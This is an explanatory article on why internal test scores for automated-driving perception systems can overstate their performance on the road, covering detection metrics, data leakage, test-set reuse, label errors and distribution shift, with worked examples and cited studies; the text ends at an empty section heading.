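# Why internal test results for safety-critical perception can overstate performance on the road, and what independent verification adds

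## What does a score on an internal test set measure?

Driver-assistance and automated driving systems brake and steer according to what their sensors register around the vehicle. The perception component is the software that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. It typically relies on machine learning. Developers fit a model, usually a neural network, to many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, vehicles and signs, instead of writing rules for what each looks like. They then run the model on other marked images that were not used in the fitting. The internal test score is how often the model's output agrees with the marks on those images. This score can be a good deal better than field performance, which is how the system performs on the roads and in the conditions it meets in service.

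A perception component can underestimate a road user's speed, report a pedestrian as a cyclist, or miss the pedestrian entirely. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats these as separate uncertainties about state, class and existence. Detection scores mostly concern existence, meaning whether an object is there and roughly where it is.

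### One frame through a pedestrian detector

A test set might include a camera frame of a crossing with four pedestrians. Before the test, an annotator draws a rectangle around each pedestrian, and these labelled boxes serve as the truth. The detector receives only the pixels and outputs its own boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* against reading this confidence as the probability that the detection is correct.

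The test software now has to decide which predicted boxes match which labelled boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Under the common threshold of 0.5, this is a hit (a true positive). Under a threshold of 0.75, it counts as two errors, a false alarm (a false positive) because the predicted box matches no label, and a miss (a false negative) because the labelled pedestrian has no matching box.

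Say the detector outputs five boxes for this frame. Sorted by confidence, with the running totals beside them, they look like this:

| Confidence of the box | Result | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | hit | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.90 | hit | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 0.70 | false alarm | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 0.60 | hit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | false alarm | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

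Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, hits / (hits + misses). Precision is the share of its detections that are real, hits / (hits + false alarms). Developers set a confidence threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. At 0.5 this detector has three hits, one false alarm and one miss, so recall and precision are both 0.75. The miss is the fourth pedestrian, who has no box at any threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but also one detected pedestrian, so precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.50. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) describes this trade-off in general terms.

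Average precision summarizes the table as the area under the precision-recall curve. Here that is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these areas over all object classes, and *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) calls it the most common measure in the field. mAP has a lenient and a strict form, which *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) writes as mAP@0.50 (one IoU threshold) and mAP@0.50:0.95 (the mean over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05). If the same detector had an average precision of 0.95 on cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.82, a respectable score that doesn't show that the detector missed a pedestrian.

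Even these simple counts depend on judgement. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) gives the example of a truck of which the detector finds only the rear end. The detection may not match the truck by either IoU or the distance between box centres (a common limit is 2 metres). The truck is then counted as a miss plus a false alarm, although its rear end was the part that mattered to the car behind. Teams must also decide whether to count a miss when a cyclist is hidden behind a lorry, or when the detector drops one frame in the middle of a long track. Two teams can decide differently and publish different recall figures for the same detector. Hoss also explains that there is no fourth count, for correct rejections, because an object list has no entries for empty places.

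### Which data the score comes from

Developers divide their marked images by use. They use training data to fit the model's internal parameters. They use a second portion, which machine-learning engineers call the validation set, to make the other design and training choices, such as the size of the network and when to stop training. Together, these two portions are the development data. Developers keep internal test data out of both steps, then use them to compare finished candidates and pick one. Verification data are hidden from the developers. Other people use them to check the chosen model against its safety requirements, and only after the developers consider it fit for release.

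These names follow *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), but they are used loosely elsewhere. Abrecht and colleagues also count the test set as development data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a division into training and test subsets, often with a third for model selection. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know who could see the data and how many decisions they made using it.

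"Validation" causes confusion because machine learning and safety engineering use the word differently. In machine learning, validation is a step in tuning. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act adopts this sense, defining validation data as data for evaluating and tuning a system, and testing data as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. In safety engineering, verification means determining whether a product meets its requirements, while validation means determining whether those requirements are adequate for safety. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Gesina Schwalbe takes this contrast from ISO 26262, the automotive standard on failures of electrical and electronic systems. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes verification as "Are we building the system right?" and validation as "Are we building the right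 system?"

Hawkins and colleagues give a sample requirement that the component shall identify any person present in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Verification means testing whether the detector reaches 0.93, while validation means asking whether 0.93 is enough and whether the area extends far enough ahead for the car to stop. A detector can therefore pass verification without being validated. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer specification on AI in road vehicles, makes the same distinction. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers verify that the AI system meets its own requirements, and validate that it still achieves the purpose of those requirements once it is part of the larger system. An internal test score is at best early evidence for verification, and a good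 result on what developers call a "validation set" is not safety validation.

### The score as an estimate

An internal score measures how well a perception system performs on a particular set of images. Developers care about it because they take it as an estimate of the error rate on the road, which they cannot measure in advance.

No manufacturer offers a system for every road, so "the road" has to be defined first. Engineers do this by stating an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light) in which they intend the system to work. The vocabulary standard ISO/TS 14812 gives a narrow example in its entry *operational design domain*, limited to low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather with good lane markings. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New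 global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules require manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users in it, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A domain of this sort lists what may occur but not how often. It may include rain, for example, but a score depends on whether rain makes up 2% or 30% of the frames. Abrecht and colleagues therefore work with a distribution over the domain, meaning how often each situation actually arises, and point out that developers only ever have a sample of it.

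Write $f$ for the detector, $x$ for a camera frame, $y$ for the objects truly in it, and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is (the share of pedestrians missed, for instance). Test frames come from a distribution $P_{\text{test}}$, and frames in service from $P_{\text{road}}$. With $n$ test frames, the internal test error is the average

$$\hat R_{\text{test}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

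It estimates the expected error under the test distribution,

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{test}}}[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

whereas field error is the expectation under the road's distribution,

$$R_{\text{road}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{road}}}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The distance between the measured number and the wanted one then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{road}}-\hat R_{\text{test}}=(R_{\text{road}}-R_{\text{test}})+(R_{\text{test}}-\hat R_{\text{test}}).$$

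The first bracket is zero if test frames and road frames follow the same distribution. The second averages out to zero if the test frames played no part in building or choosing $f$, and it shrinks as $n$ grows if the frames are independent. Every held-out score therefore relies on the assumption that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the road frames (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), and that the developers use them only once. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) states the first half as the assumption that cases in deployment follow the distribution of the training examples. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) objects that practitioners often treat the i.i.d. requirement as a minor detail when it is fundamental to the method.

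The assumption that correlations in the training data will recur in service is fundamental because it lets developers ignore why a detector works. Suppose a pedestrian detector relies partly on zebra stripes near the person. It will score well on test frames in which people also stand on zebra stripes, and that score will be accurate for roads where people cross only there. The score will be too high for any other road, and developers can't tell this from the score alone.

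Even when the assumption holds, the estimate has a margin of error. A recall of 0.90 on 1,000 independent pedestrians has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095, so the 95% interval is roughly ±0.02. But if the 1,000 labelled boxes show 50 people in 20 consecutive frames each, and the detector finds each person in all of the frames or in none, the effective sample size is 50 and the interval is about ±0.08. Published scores rarely come with such intervals. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 conference papers on computer vision and language and found mostly point estimates with no measure of uncertainty. The vision papers also relied heavily on i.i.d. test data.

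The first bracket can be large even if the detector doesn't change. For example, a detector might have a recall of 0.95 by day and 0.70 by night (invented figures), and be tested on a set in which 90% of the pedestrians appear by day. Its overall recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925. If 40% of the pedestrians it meets in service appear at night, its recall there is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85, and the share of pedestrians it misses doubles from 7.5% to 15%. The day and night recalls are each a score on a slice, a subset of the test data that shares a feature. If a developer reports both, anyone can recalculate the overall recall for a different mix of day and night.

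### How the score and the road come apart

Six things can break the link between the internal score and field performance, and Abrecht and colleagues discuss all of them as sources of danger in driving perception:

- The test data depend on the training data, as when near-identical frames from one drive land in both sets, which is a form of data leakage (information from the test data reaching the model or its developers before the test).
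- Developers test many candidates on the same images and keep the winner, whose score then owes something to luck with those images.
- Annotators overlook or misplace objects, so that the score measures agreement with faulty labels.
- The mix of situations on the road differs from the mix in the data (distribution shift), because the cars drive in other cities or other weather, carry another camera, or meet something new, as happened when electric scooters arrived.
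- Rare and dangerous situations, such as a child running out in front of a fast car, appear too seldom in the test set for anyone to say how the detector handles them.
- The measure itself does not track driving safety, since an average that weights all objects equally gives a pedestrian far down the road the same weight as one just ahead of the bumper.

The effect of one broken assumption can depend on which others have already failed. For example, a new camera may worsen a detector's performance a little by day and a lot at night. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), a paper on medical language models whose notation also applies to perception, expresses the gap between benchmark and deployment as a sum with one term for each broken assumption, but these interactions make the sum only approximate.

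Some items on the list can make the score too low. When an annotator misses a pedestrian whom the detector finds, the test software records a false alarm and the score comes out too low. Distant and half-hidden people can also lower an average, even if they have no bearing on the car's next few seconds. Other test sets are deliberately hard. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data that test models "to breaking point", and their example combines fog, rain, ice, high beams and an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road, which are all within the operating domain but rarely occur together. A detector can score low on such a set and still work well on ordinary days. On a test set with 80% of its pedestrians at night, the invented detector above would have a recall of 0.75, ten points below the 0.85 that it achieves on the road.

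## How do overlapping data, repeated testing and faulty labels inflate the score?

Driving data are prone to leakage, repeated use and faulty labels, and these mostly push the internal test score up.

### Frames and streets on both sides of the split

A pedestrian who waits at a kerb for three seconds appears in 30 nearly identical frames from a camera that records ten frames a second. If developers set aside a random 30% of all their frames for testing, about nine of the pedestrian's frames go into the test set and the rest into the training set. The detector can then find the pedestrian in the test frames because it has memorised the training frames, and the test software counts the same hit as it would if the detector had learned to recognise pedestrians it hadn't seen before.

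The usual remedy is to split the data by drive, so that every frame of one recording stays on the same side of the split. But a car may film the same crossing again a week later, and that drive can end up on the other side. Abbaspour and colleagues' paper on dataset safety lists both kinds of overlap as common violations of "independence", one of the required dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measures how much a model's score can rise when training and test data share streets. It studies online mapping, in which a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from current sensor data, without a stored map. Researchers mostly train and test these models on two public datasets, nuScenes (1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore) and Argoverse 2 (1,000 in six US cities). Both datasets assign each drive to only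 one of the training, validation and test sets. But the drives cover only about 5 square kilometres in nuScenes and 17 in Argoverse 2, so the cars often returned to the same places. In nuScenes, 79.4% of the validation frames and 85.5% of the test frames lie within 5 metres of a training frame. In Argoverse 2, the shares are 45.0% and 41.9%.

The researchers drew new splits with training, validation and test frames in separate areas of the same cities, and kept the mix of neighbourhoods similar. They retrained and retested the published models. Every model scored lower. The average drop was more than 35 mAP points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. MapTRv2, one of the strongest, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

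Two further results point to memory as the cause. A model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road that none of the cameras could see, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. After training on the new split, it drew neither. The researchers also gave MapTRv2 four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, which tests on streets used in training, but by at most 0.7 points on the new split, which tests on separate streets.

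Testing on separate streets also changed some conclusions about design. Mapping models need a "lifting" step, which converts camera images into a bird's-eye view. The MapTR paper had found a technique called GKT to be the best. On separate nuScenes streets, another technique, BEVFormer, scored slightly higher (20.6 against 19.0), but the differences were too small to name a winner. Depth supervision, which also trains the network to estimate how far away things are, had raised MapTRv2's score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split. With separate streets, it made no significant difference on nuScenes and none at all on Argoverse 2 (48.8 with and without it). The ranking of complete methods stayed mostly the same, so the leaky split was a reasonable guide to which published model was better, but it was a poor guide to how well any of them performed and which parts of them helped.

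Streets shared between training and test data probably inflate the score less for pedestrian detection than for road-edge detection. Road edges, and usually traffic signs, stay where they are, so a model that recognizes a street can reproduce them from its training, whereas pedestrians and moving cars are different on every visit. Whether the overlap makes a test unfair also depends on where the system will operate. Testing on streets the developers have filmed is fair for a robotaxi that will only ever serve those streets, but not for a car that anyone can buy and drive anywhere.

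### Adding leakage step by step

In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on object detection by deliberately leaking test data into the training set. They trained a common detector, YOLOv7, on five of the seven drives in Cirrus, a set of 6,285 camera images from Silicon Valley, and tested it on the other two. Then they copied a random 10% of the test images into the training set, removed the same number of training images, and trained again. They continued in steps of 10% until the training set contained the whole test set, and averaged ten repetitions of each step. They did the same with KITTI, an older, very widely used driving dataset.

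| Share of test images copied into training | Recall, Cirrus | mAP, Cirrus | mAP, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.469 | 0.486 | 0.852 |
| 10% | 0.563 | 0.595 | 0.856 |
| 20% | 0.628 | 0.701 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 0.680 | 0.760 | 0.889 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.835 | 0.921 |

On Cirrus, leaking the first 10% of the test images raised recall more than copying alone can explain. If the detector had found every object in the leaked images and had not improved on the rest, recall would have risen from 0.469 to about 0.52 (0.9 × 0.469 + 0.1 × 1). It rose to 0.563, so the detector must also have improved on test images that had not leaked, presumably because most of them were only a few frames away from one that had. This matters because real leaks involve near-copies more often than exact copies.

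The KITTI scores start much higher and barely change. KITTI's official test images have no public labels, so Babu and colleagues split the labelled images themselves, using the first 5,231 for training and the other 2,250 for testing. This split already had leakage before they copied any images. They compared images by perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for similar-looking pictures, and found 851 pairs of training and test images with identical codes in KITTI and none in Cirrus.

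They suggest using the flat curve to detect leakage. If copying the first 10% and 20% of the test images into the training set barely raises the score, the split was probably leaking already. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model that starts at 0.852 has little room to improve. The matching hashes are stronger evidence, but only of leakage in splits that researchers make this way from KITTI's labelled folder, not in the official benchmark.

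Test images can also leak into a model through pretraining, before the developer has collected any data. Many detectors start from a network pretrained on images from the web, where public test sets are also available. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images, for test images from general photo datasets. They found identical or nearly identical copies of 4.6% of the images from COCO and 10.7% of those from OpenImages. In a third dataset, ImageNet, a model pretrained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the images with a near-copy in LAION, against 53.5% of those without a copy. Leakage can also lower a score when the copies have different labels. Networks trained on ImageNet correctly classified only about 30% of the test pictures that also appeared in its training set under a different label. None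 of these are driving datasets, and a carmaker's private recordings are unlikely to be on the web, so leakage through pretraining mostly affects scores on public benchmarks.

### How leaks arise in a company, and who notices

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers from two perception teams at one carmaker. Most of those who had encountered leakage blamed how the data was split. One engineer had pooled images from several vehicles and divided them at random, 70% to 30%. Another pointed to constant re-splitting, which leaves no test data that the model has never seen. One had deliberately let data leak in a pilot study because there was too little data, and the company never released that model. In another case, the data included drives along the same road in opposite directions. Images from these drives show the same place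 with quite different pixels, so a check for similar images would probably miss the overlap, while GPS positions would reveal it.

All six people who prepared data or built and tested models had come across leakage, some of them only in academic or personal projects. The two system designers and two verification engineers said they had not encountered it in their daily work. They tended to think about whether test data covered the right scenarios. So the people who notice leaks are largely those whose own models are being scored.

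The first sign of a leak was often a score that looked "too good to be true", for instance in situations where the team had little data. A score only looks suspicious when the leak is large. If a leak lifts recall from 0.85 to 0.90, the team will probably mistake the gain for progress. The engineers said they had caught the industrial cases in early trials, long before production. But people can only report the leaks they noticed, so ten interviews at one company can't show how many others went unnoticed.

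The engineers' remedies were mostly simple: split the data by time and place, compare new images with existing ones before adding them, and keep a fixed test set from other locations. None of these stops a team from reusing the same test set too often.

### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose a team trains 100 detectors that are all equally good, each with a true recall of 0.90, and tests them on the same 1,000 independent pedestrians. Each measured recall has a standard error $\sigma$ of 0.0095, so the scores scatter around 0.90, and the team keeps the detector with the highest. If the scores vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value:

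$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx r + c_m\,\sigma = 0.90 + 2.5 \times 0.0095 \approx 0.924.$$

Here $r$ is the true recall, and $c_m$ grows with the number of models $m$, from about 1.5 for 10 models to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The best-scoring of 100 models appears to miss 7.6% of pedestrians instead of 10%, though it is no better than the other 99. On 1,000 new pedestrians, its recall would be 0.90 on average.

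Repeated testing can inflate the score even if nobody has trained on the test data and the split is perfect. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give the example of 1,000 classifiers that each guess the outcome of 20 coin flips. There is an 18% chance that at least one of them gets 90% or more right. The highest observed score is a biased estimate of the best model's true performance, and they argue that machine-learning research routinely reports that score as the true performance.

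Real candidates from one team are less independent than this. They share training data and much of their design, so they tend to miss the same pedestrians. If the correlation between their scores is $\rho$, part of the random error moves all the scores up or down together and gives no model an advantage. Only the rest can produce a lucky winner, and the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx r + c_m\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

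With a correlation of 0.8, the expected best score falls from 0.924 to 0.911. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that modern image classifiers are very similar and that, both in theory and in experiments, this similarity allows a test set to be reused more times before its scores become inflated.

Repeated frames make the problem worse. In the earlier case of 50 people in 20 frames each, the best of 100 independent models would score about 0.99 on average, although its true recall is still 0.90.

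The example also assumes that the team chooses its 100 models in advance. In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next, so they gradually learn about the test set even if they never see the images. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this a slow information leak. It cites the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, whose organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024.

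### How much reuse has cost in practice

The best-known attempts to measure this damage found less of it than the theory might suggest. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy was 4% to 10% lower on the new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extends the experiment to ImageNet and also reports a significant drop.

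Overfitting to the old test images through repeated testing explains little of the drop in accuracy on the new ones. The models ranked almost exactly the same on both sets, and each point of accuracy gained on the old set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the longest history of tuning behind them, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models are brittle, and that even tiny differences in how people collect the images can reduce accuracy. The old scores still overstated how well the models would do on new images.

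Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, on which teams see their score after every submission, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. A team that has tuned its model to the public part should therefore do worse on the private part. In most competitions the two scores were very close, and even among the best submissions the gap was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test examples and another in which about 4,000 recordings came from seven people.

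Both studies are now old, and later work is a little less reassuring. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which looks back on 15 years of competitions, warns that teams can easily overfit the public score. However, some of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps, so they show that overfitting happens but not how often. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the public ranking, and finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Møllersen and Holsbø, in a 2026 revision of their paper, read several of the analyses by Roelofs and colleagues as signs of overfitting. This reading has some support, since the gaps among top submissions were larger than the simplest model of chance predicts, though still small.

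The size of the test set explains much of the difference between theory and experience. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. If 100 independent models all had a true accuracy of 0.90, choosing the one that scored best on that set would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the measured accuracy. On a slice with 200 children, the same selection would raise the measured recall from a true 0.90 to about 0.95. Driving data also come in clips, which makes them more like the recordings of seven people than like 50,000 separate photographs. A team can probably trust the Kaggle result for its overall score on a large and varied test set, but it has much less reason to do so for the small slices that matter most to safety.

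### Wrong labels

Even a new test set, used once, can only measure agreement with its labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) checked the labels of four public datasets, including two from driving, KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every object in sight over several rounds and drew new boxes, and at least eleven people judged the class of each object. Experts then checked a sample of the images for visible objects that had no label. The original labels left out 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, while the new labels still left out 11.6% and 3.8%.

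The KITTI figure sounds worse than it is. The original annotators had marked some regions as "don't care", and the experts counted the objects there as missing. A stricter comparison includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most people. By that measure the errors, as a share of the original labels, were:

| Error in the original labels | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
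| Object without a box | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 1.2% | 0.1% |

These rates are small next to a recall of 0.47, but large if a developer wants to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians.

With the new labels, YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 mAP over strict thresholds, while Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This is probably because YOLOv8-L had learned which objects KITTI's annotators label and which they skip. Skipping the same objects raised its score on the old test labels, while Grounding DINO lost points for finding them. Penquitt and colleagues say that rankings stayed largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six to first. On Cityscapes, all six detectors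 scored higher with the new labels, so incomplete labels do not always inflate scores.

Labelled 3D boxes can be misplaced when objects move during a lidar scan. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and in that time a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. The annotation has a single time stamp, but the annotator may fit the box to points that the lidar recorded earlier or later. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) examined ten drives from each of three datasets and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, more than the usual 2-metre matching limit. The errors grew with an object's speed and were no smaller for objects close to the car.

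To test how such errors affect a score, they randomly moved the boxes in the Argoverse 2 validation set by similar amounts. One detector's average precision dropped from 30.5 to 26.0, a loss larger than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best method. This is probably at the upper end of the effect, because the error estimate came from the ten Argoverse 2 drives with the fastest traffic.

Random label errors like these lower a score, but systematic errors can raise it. In the Argoverse 2 drives, the original boxes tended to sit too far forward. A detector trained on them can learn the same offset, and if the test labels share it, the detector's misplaced boxes will be scored as correct.

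### Labels made with help from a model

The same thing can happen when a model helps to make the labels. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so companies run large models over their recordings and have people correct the results. Abbaspour and colleagues describe this as normal practice for large driving datasets, and note that the remaining errors are hard to predict, so people are slow to find them.

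The danger depends on whether the labelling model and the detector miss the same objects. Suppose there are 1,000 pedestrians (invented figures again). The labelling model misses 50, and the reviewers fail to add them. The detector under test misses 100, so its true recall is 0.90. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, about 5 of the detector's 100 misses have no label. The detector then finds 855 of the 950 labelled pedestrians, so its measured recall is 855/950 = 0.90, which is correct. The labelling errors lower only its measured precision, because the 45 unlabelled pedestrians it detects are counted as false alarms.

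Now suppose that both models tend to miss the same people, such as those in dark clothes at night, and that 40 of the 50 unlabelled pedestrians are among the detector's misses. The detector then finds 890 of the 950 labelled pedestrians, for a measured recall of 0.937. The test set leaves out 40 of the detector's 100 misses, and those 40 are probably the hardest cases. A bigger test set with labels from the same process would overstate recall by the same amount, with a smaller margin of error.

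Evidence on how often this happens in driving data is indirect. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggesting a class to annotators raised its share of the votes by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects and 6 for Cityscapes, but had no such effect on KITTI. The suggestions came from other annotators, but people may well defer to a model in the same way. A missing box is harder to correct than a wrong class, because the reviewer has no suggestion to question.

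Developers also use models to look for label errors, but these models miss many errors too. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods that compare a detector's output with the labels. The best method sorted the detections that matched no label by confidence. At its best setting, it found 62% of the real errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes. The detector had put a box on almost all of the objects with missing or faulty labels in Cityscapes, but often with such low confidence that the method passed over them. To find them all, someone would have to check about 67 boxes for every real error.

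## How much do detectors lose when the place, weather or camera changes?

Even if a team splits its data cleanly, uses its test set only once and labels every pedestrian correctly, the score describes only the kind of driving in that test set. The remaining problem is distribution shift, the gap between $R_{\text{test}}$ and $R_{\text{road}}$. Published experiments have found losses from a few points to most of the score, depending on what changed and how the researchers measured the loss.

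### What can change

The mildest change is in how often familiar conditions occur. A developer's recording cars may drive mostly in office hours, while customers commute in the dark for half the year. The detector has trained on night scenes, but they make up a larger share of customers' driving than of the developer's recordings.

A new place or season can also bring objects and weather that are rare or absent in the detector's training data. Data from German streets probably contains no yellow American school buses, and data from southern California contains little falling snow. The developers can't tell from their own test set how the detector will handle these things, because they are rare or absent there too.

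The same image can have different correct answers in different countries. A round sign with a red border and the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in France and 50 miles per hour in Britain. A sign-recognition system trained in France will misread identical-looking signs in Britain, and a French test set of any size will not reveal the error.

In the earlier notation, frames and objects have a joint distribution $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. A different mix and new appearances both change $P(x)$, how often each frame occurs. The speed-limit sign changes $P(y\mid x)$, the correct answer for a given frame.

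These changes also affect a car that never leaves its home town. Carmakers bring out new models, road works put temporary signs and barriers on familiar streets, and camera lenses gather dirt and scratches. Dirt on a lens is particularly dangerous because it covers the same part of every image, so it can hide the same pedestrian for many frames in a row. A test set recorded with clean sensors two years ago contains none of these changes.

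### Correcting for a different mix

If only the mix has changed, developers can reweight the recall on each slice, as in the earlier example of day and night. Let $r_c$ be the recall in condition $c$, and $w_c$ the share of pedestrians who appear in that condition. The overall recall is

$$r=\sum_c w_c\,r_c.$$

If a detector has a recall of 0.98 by day and 0.85 at night (invented figures), its overall recall is 0.967 on a test set with 90% of its pedestrians by day and 0.928 in a service with 60% by day. The same model misses 3.3% of pedestrians in the test and 7.2% in service.

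The corrected figure is less certain than the original. If the test set has 1,000 independent pedestrians, 40% of the new estimate depends on only the 100 who appear at night, so the 95% interval grows from about ±0.011 to about ±0.029.

The correction also needs data from every condition. If 5% of the pedestrians in service appear in snow and the test set has no snow, overall recall could be anywhere from 0.95 × 0.928 = 0.882 (the detector misses everyone in snow) to 0.932 (it misses no one). The correction also assumes that recall within each condition is the same on the road as in the test. "Night" covers both a lit high street and an unlit country lane, so a team that recorded only high streets will get the wrong recall estimate for country lanes.

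### From Germany to the United States

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) describes the best-known experiment on moving a detector between countries. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained PointRCNN, a lidar-based detector, separately on five datasets: KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe on clear days; three from American cities; and nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore. They then tested each version on all five, and counted a car as found if the predicted 3D box had an IoU of at least 0.7 with the label.

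The version of the detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 82.5 on KITTI's easiest cars, which are fully visible and within 30 metres. On the easiest cars in Waymo's American data, it scored 11.9, while the version trained on Waymo scored 85.3. An internal test in Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, would not have shown this drop.

Most of the loss came from wrong box sizes. When the researchers lowered the IoU threshold to 0.4 or less, versions trained on other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the version trained there, so they had found the cars but drawn the boxes badly. The researchers then gave each detected car its true size without changing its position or direction. This raised the KITTI-trained version's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1.

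The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long, while in Germany it was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. A lidar measures mainly the sides of a car that face it, so a detector viewing a car from behind has to infer its length from training examples. In the terms above, much of this difference is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, because the correct box for similar points on a tailgate is longer in the United States than in Germany.

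Reducing this loss took little new data. Resizing the cars in the KITTI training data to the American average and training further raised the score to 53.3, and further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised it to 70.9. Adding the average size difference to the detector's predicted boxes helped little, giving a score of 16.2, because the detector had already partly adjusted its box sizes and the addition overshot.

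The detector could also have scored 11.9 by missing most of the cars, which would be far more dangerous. Readers of a cross-country result therefore need to know whether the score dropped because the detector missed cars or because it misplaced the boxes around them.

Comparing a detector's score on its own dataset with its score on another can also mislead, because some datasets are easier than others. The version trained on nuScenes had a bird's-eye-view score of 73.4 on nuScenes and 89.0 on Lyft. The nuScenes lidar has only 32 beams and gives sparse points, and Wang and colleagues concluded that good sensors matter more in testing than in training. It is fairer to compare the 89.0 with the score of a detector trained on Lyft, which was 90.2 on the Lyft data.

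### Pedestrians in other cities

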